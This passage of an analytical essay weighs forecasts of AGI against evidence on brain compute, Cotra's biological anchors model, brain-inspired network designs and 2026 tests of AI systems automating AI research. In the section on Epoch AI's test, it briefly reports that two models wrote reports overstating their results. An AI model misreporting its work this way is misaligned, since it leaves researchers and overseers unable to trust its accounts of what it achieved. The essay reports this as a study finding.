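The strongest point in *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is that most known ways of learning from less data use more compute. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing system, builds an internal model of each game and plans inside it. After the equivalent of two hours of play, it beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed badly at some others, scoring 100 points in *Private Eye*, where the human score was about 70,000. Byrnes objects that counting only real games makes such systems look more data-efficient than they are, since they also train on a lot of imagined play.

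There are exceptions. In one 2026 experiment that the post describes, researchers first trained a language model on patterns from simple grid simulations, which contain no language. The model then learned from real text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Gains of that size are useful but tiny compared with the gap.

Byrnes and the post's author also argued about learning to drive. A teenager learns in about 30 hours, but only after some 18 years of other experience. Byrnes says no existing general-purpose algorithm could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, reading, and watching videos, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The author agrees that some ideas are missing but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match a human driver after about two years of varied driving, which is still far more time on the road than a teenager needs.

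Helm-Burger expects progress without more chips, which requires savings in compute as well as in data. The brain is a less impressive example of saving compute than of saving data. Training the largest version of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, took nearly 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At Helm-Burger's own estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, twenty years of brain activity take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, only 60 times less. A person learns from tens of thousands of times less text than the model, but the brain performs roughly a thousand times as much computation per word. Much of that computation is used for seeing and moving.

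Using Byrnes's bound of 10^14 FLOP/s raises the difference to a factor of 600. The true difference should be larger, because Llama 3.1 could not do everything an adult can, and nobody knows how much more training that would have taken. But this comparison does not directly support the millionfold improvement in Helm-Burger's "worst likely case". An algorithm could in principle be far more efficient than the brain, but animals are not evidence for that.

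Energy use suggests that the brain has a real advantage over learning machines, partly because of its hardware. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, calculates that 25 years of human life use about as much energy as training a language model with around 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The brain keeps its memory where it computes, and a better program on ordinary chips would not reproduce that part of the advantage. Olin-Ammentorp also stresses that a brain can use new information immediately, whereas engineers usually train a model first and run it afterwards. This ability to learn while working is close to what Helm-Burger means by mastery.

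### A network modelled on the brain's wiring

Helm-Burger's own proposed design addresses a different problem, AI interpretability. They outlined it in a Foresight talk titled *Bottlenecks in the Brain: how inspiration from the human connectome could improve AI interpretability*. A connectome is a map of a brain's connections. According to the talk's abstract, data from the Human Connectome Project reveal "surprisingly narrow informational bottlenecks" between parts of the brain. Helm-Burger describes a modular structure in which some boundaries shift and some bottlenecks stay fixed, and proposes a machine learning architecture based on it.

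The hoped-for benefit is "functional localization", meaning each ability would have an identifiable place in the network. In an ordinary transformer, all layers read from and write to one shared stream of numbers, so researchers struggle to tell which part does what. If modules could communicate only through narrow channels, researchers could watch those channels or switch off a single module, which would make the model easier to understand and steer.

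Helm-Burger says this depends on the architecture being competitive with existing models. That is a serious condition, because a narrow channel also limits what one part of a network can learn from another. Foresight lists the talk among its recordings, but Helm-Burger mentions no experiment in the abstract, and no results from a trained network have turned up.

The brain data are also less direct than the word "informational" suggests. The Human Connectome Project scanned about 1,200 healthy young adults. Its diffusion scans track water moving along bundles of nerve fibres, and software reconstructs the bundles' likely routes. Its functional scans record changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity by several seconds. These scans can show that few fibres seem to join two regions, or that activity in the two tends to rise and fall together.

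Neither scan measures how much information passes between regions. Diffusion scans don't show which way signals travel, and the smallest volume they can distinguish is a little over a millimetre across and can contain many thousands of fibres. The software can also miss bundles that cross or bend sharply. A thin connection is a reasonable clue to a bottleneck, but a few busy fibres carrying varied signals could pass more information than a thick bundle carrying repetitive ones. The scans may still be good enough to inspire an architecture, which doesn't have to copy the brain accurately to work.

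### Tests of brain-inspired designs

Researchers working independently of Helm-Burger have also tested brain-inspired networks. The best-known recent case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. One module works slowly on the overall plan and another works quickly on details. Its designers based this on brain regions that operate at different speeds. With only 27 million weights and about a thousand training examples, the model scored 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples, and outperformed some far larger language models of the time.

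ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, then tested the model on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%. When its researchers replaced the two-speed design with an ordinary transformer of similar size, performance barely changed. Much of the gain came from training the model to revise its answer repeatedly. Training on altered copies of the puzzles and on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle also mattered. As Helm-Burger would expect, the result suggests that small models can get much more out of little data, at least on a narrow task. But it gives almost no support to the idea that the improvement came from imitating the brain.

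Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a language model that researchers at the Swiss university EPFL introduced in 2025, comes closer to what Helm-Burger proposed in the talk. Each of its layers is divided into four modules, modelled on brain networks that handle language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Removing a module made the model worse at the corresponding tasks, and the researchers could steer its answers by favouring one module over another. The model did at least as well on reasoning benchmarks as comparable models without the modules.

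This is evidence that localising abilities need not reduce performance, at least in fairly small models. But the EPFL researchers got their modules to specialise by first training each one on examples chosen for it. They did not restrict communication between the modules, so whether bottlenecks alone would produce the same specialisation remains untested.

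## Forecasts built on brain compute, and the record to late 2026

Since the 1980s, researchers have used estimates of brain compute to predict when AGI will arrive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a short history. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three worked from the number of operations a brain performs each second. Cotra's biological anchors method also estimates the compute needed to train an AGI, which gave a much later date than Kurzweil's or Legg's.

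### How Cotra's model works

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra tries to predict when a company could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. That is a threshold close to AGI.

She starts with brain compute, which she puts at about 10^15 FLOP/s, following Carlsmith. She multiplies this by ten because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less efficient than brains, so her model needs 10^16 FLOP/s to run. Training compute then comes from a formula:

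*Training compute* = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α

*F* is the 10^16 FLOP for each second of human-speed thought. *KP*^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of weights *P*. *H* is the "effective horizon", or how many seconds of activity it takes to tell whether a change to the network made it better or worse. The horizon is short for predicting the next word and could be years for running a company. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty.

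She expected a network of this size to have about 3 × 10^14 weights. With a horizon of 30 seconds and roughly one example per weight, training takes 10^16 × 30 × 3 × 10^14, or about 10^32 FLOP. Cotra used three ranges of horizon and also tried three other anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the results:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
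| Brain-sized network with a short, medium or long horizon | 10^32, 3 × 10^34 or 10^37 | 65% in total |
| Network with as many weights as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| All the computation in animals' nervous systems during evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| One human childhood and youth | 10^28 | 5% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low.

The last step is to find the year when someone could afford the required compute. One dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, according to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output.

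On these assumptions, a company in 2040 could buy 5 × 10^30 FLOP for about $180 billion. Better algorithms would make that equivalent to about 10^33 FLOP in 2020 terms, enough for the short-horizon network but only about one twenty-fifth of what the medium-horizon one needs. Cotra combined all the anchors and estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

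### Why the forecast was too late

Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in 2022, mainly because she thought AI could transform the world by automating only AI research, since the resulting systems could automate the rest of science. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* uses a similar idea. It extends Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up research on software and chips before AGI arrives. The extended model's median was 2043.

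In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looked back at both models. The important quantity is effective compute, which combines training FLOP with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, and over five years that difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. When the forecaster John Crox put the observed rates into Davidson's model, its predicted date for AGI moved to 2030.

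Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra expected to be about 30% a year but turned out to be 200%. She had admitted to spending less time on this part than on any other. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate for transformative AI because it seemed a harder problem. Even the 16-month rate would have given only 68% a year, so her caution explains only part of the error.

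Helm-Burger had been right to think algorithms deserved more attention. But available compute grew 3.6-fold a year over the same period, slightly faster than the threefold annual gain from algorithms. The two contributed about equally to recent progress, so it is hard to tell from the historical record alone whether either was the main constraint. Alexander also finds that no new paradigm had replaced deep learning by early 2026. Progress came sooner than Cotra expected, and it came without the kind of algorithm Helm-Burger thinks is missing.

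### The lifetime anchor

Cotra gave little weight to the anchor closest to Helm-Burger's view, the computation a brain performs on the way to adulthood. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in thirty years (about 10^9 seconds). If Carlsmith's figure is 10 to 100 times too high, as Helm-Burger argued in spring 2024, the total is only 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP.

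For her lifetime anchor, Cotra started from 10^24 FLOP and multiplied it by about 1,000 because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than brains. She then raised the estimate again, because the lowest values implied that a company could already have trained transformative AI. Byrnes disputes both changes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*. He assumes that human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm nobody has found yet. On that assumption, companies could not have run the algorithm in 2019, so their failure to train AGI then is no evidence that the anchor is too low.

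One of Cotra's reasons for the factor of 1,000 was that human inventions tend to use far more energy than their natural counterparts. Byrnes replies, and seems right, that this counts the same disadvantage twice. By his rough figure for chip efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would draw 200 kilowatts, while a brain draws 20 watts, so the estimate already includes a ten-thousandfold energy disadvantage. Her other main reason, that neural networks need far more data than people do, is harder to dismiss, and it stops applying only when somebody finds the better algorithm.

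Companies have since trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run with a widely used public estimate is probably the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the lifetime total at Carlsmith's central figure and 5,000 to 50,000 times the total at Helm-Burger's lower estimate. Some 2026 models have probably used more, but their makers seldom publish the numbers.

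A low estimate of brain compute can't easily explain why such runs have not produced AGI. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, thirty years of brain activity comes to 10^26 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took five times that. So unless the brain does much more computation than Carlsmith thinks plausible, a shortage of raw training compute doesn't explain the gap between these models and people. Either the models learn less efficiently, or people start with something valuable from evolution, or both.

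This is good evidence for half of Helm-Burger's position. It shows that current methods are inefficient by the brain's standard, but not how long it will take to find better ones. The argument is also hard to refute by building bigger models, because every larger run that falls short of AGI makes current algorithms look worse.

### Helm-Burger's dates

In spring 2024, Helm-Burger differed from Cotra in using a lower figure for the brain's computing power and in expecting a breakthrough in algorithms where her model has a smooth trend. The timing of the breakthrough affects the forecast much more than the lower figure does. Suppose Cotra's estimate for the brain is 100 times too high, the largest correction Helm-Burger proposes. In her neural network anchors, the numbers of weights and training examples would fall too, so training compute would drop by up to 10,000 times. At the recent growth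 rate of 10.7 times a year, that brings AGI forward by only about four years.

In the forum profile, Helm-Burger gives "timelines of around 2024-2027" for cheap and broadly competent AGI. In the spring 2024 comment, he forecasts that a model at about the level of GPT-5 or GPT-6 would automate the search for algorithms, and that the breakthroughs would come between spring 2026 and spring 2027.

One reader agreed that Cotra and Carlsmith probably overestimate the brain's computing power and that current algorithms are inefficient, but did not expect things to happen so quickly. The reader gave no reason or alternative date. Someone can accept Helm-Burger's view of the brain and still reject their timeline, because the timeline also depends on how good AI systems are at research.

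### Can AI systems do the research yet?

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and had GPT-6 models in use by autumn 2026, so the generations Helm-Burger named have arrived. Three studies from the second half of 2026 test what such models can do.

The most direct test is Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that models can invent such methods.

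Helm-Burger expected models at this level to do something very close to this, and the models mostly failed. But this is only one problem, and a company searching for algorithms could try thousands of ideas and would need only a few to work.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had answered in work not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are too few to estimate a success rate, but the study suggests that agents now have more difficulty judging what to try and what the results mean than writing code.

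OpenAI's figures are more encouraging for Helm-Burger. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finished tasks from its researchers without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

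Researchers presumably choose which tasks to hand over and may pick ones they expect an agent to manage, so the rate for all their work could be lower. They may also have handed over harder tasks as their trust grew, in which case the improvement since March is larger than it looks. A two-to-four-hour task is a small piece of a research project. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

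Agents do best when a computer can check their work. By March 2026 a writer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen agents complete software projects that would take people months or years. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) tentatively estimates that on the tasks that are easiest to check, agents succeed half the time at work that takes a person at least a month. Research on learning algorithms is partly checkable in this way, since a program can measure whether a new method lowers a model's error. But Epoch AI's task also had a measurable goal, and the models still achieved little of the improvement that humans had made.

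Other forecasters mostly expect automated research later than Helm-Burger did, but not decades later. In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance on her blog Planned Obsolescence that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year. Her test was whether the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than 25%. In a later post, *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she says progress on software had already made some of her other January forecasts look too conservative. She keeps the 10% but thinks automation is much more likely within three to five years. OpenAI's figures make it very unlikely that the leading company will pass her test by 31 December.

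A later post on Planned Obsolescence separates full automation from an earlier milestone, when AI systems could make at least some progress without humans. Cotra expects this within a couple of years and thinks it may already have happened. She expects AI labour to matter more than human labour in AI research about two years after that. Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a simple model in February that predicts 99% automation around 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns an easier milestone, when an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

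### Do better algorithms need more hardware?

Even fully automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Helm-Burger expects progress to become "untethered" from further growth in hardware, but this level of use suggests that the research itself may still depend on that growth.

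*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson, Lynch and colleagues, tries to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers tested important innovations from those years in small models and found that they explained less than a tenfold gain. Other innovations, drawn from other papers, added less than another factor of ten, leaving most of the improvement unexplained.

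They then compared transformers with LSTMs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. With this effect included, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers. A small laboratory would have seen only a fraction of that benefit. If future algorithms behave the same way, only people with a lot of hardware will get their full benefit, and a researcher testing them on a few chips might not notice the best ones.

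This weakens Helm-Burger's claim that algorithms are the main constraint, because algorithms are hard to separate from hardware when the value of one depends on the other. It weakens his forecast of a jump less, since the leading companies already own enormous numbers of chips they could use to exploit a discovery. The study also covers only past innovations, and an algorithm that learned from as little data as a child does might show its advantage immediately in a small model.

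### Which forecasts have come due

| Helm-Burger's forecast | When it falls due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, broadly competent AGI | Around 2024 to 2027 | Has not arrived, with about a year left |
| A model at GPT-5 or GPT-6 level can automate the search for algorithms | When those models appear | Wrong for GPT-5 on current evidence, undecided for GPT-6 |
| The search produces the necessary breakthroughs | Spring 2026 to spring 2027 | No public sign of them, with a few months left |
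| AI is better than the average person at nearly all computer tasks and can begin improving itself | By late 2029, in a scenario Helm-Burger puts at above 1% likelihood | Partly under way |
| First complete scan of a human brain down to its synapses | Mid-2030s | Not due |

The lack of public evidence isn't conclusive, because a company might keep a breakthrough secret. Still, OpenAI's own target for an automated researcher falls after Helm-Burger's window. Helm-Burger's dates will probably be too early by only years, whereas Cotra's original median looks likely to be about two decades too late.

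### What this would mean for policy

Helm-Burger opposes a pause on large training runs because they expect it to speed up the search for algorithms. In *A Path to Human Autonomy*, they add that a pause would work only if governments also moved the researchers and their computers to non-research work, which would be much harder to enforce.

The argument that a pause on large training runs would backfire conflicts with Helm-Burger's own forecast. Helm-Burger expects AI systems to find the breakthroughs once a model is good enough at research, and companies have so far produced such models through large training runs. A pause before a sufficiently capable model existed would delay the automated search, even if it freed some people to look for algorithms by hand. Helm-Burger sees the appeal of a pause for that reason but still thinks it would backfire. This view is more convincing if existing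 models can already do the research, but Epoch AI's test suggests that in 2026 models were not quite good enough. If the benefits of new algorithms depend on scale, a pause would also make the best ones harder to recognise.

Controlling chips is attractive because very few factories can make them, and each costs billions of dollars. Helm-Burger accepts that controls might work while only large training runs can produce dangerous AI, but expects that period to be short. An RTX 4090 performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. By a rough calculation, if better algorithms keep cutting the compute needed to a third each year, a thousand of these cards could complete the equivalent of Grok 4's training run in a year about five years from now, and one card could do so about 11 years from now.

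Faster chips or automated research would shorten these periods. Scale-dependent algorithms would lengthen them, because efficiency would improve more slowly for people with little hardware. Controls could remain useful even after a small group can train a dangerous model. Groups with more chips can run more copies of a model and do more research, so governments could use controls to keep defenders ahead of those misusing the dangerous model.

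Nationalising the leading AI companies is Helm-Burger's preferred way to buy time. They expect bureaucracy to slow the work, secrets to leak less easily, and the public to lose access to the models that speed up research elsewhere. They think this would gain "a couple of years, maybe even three". They also raise the main objection, that a president in sole control of such a powerful AI could end democracy, and say they have seen little discussion of how to prevent it.
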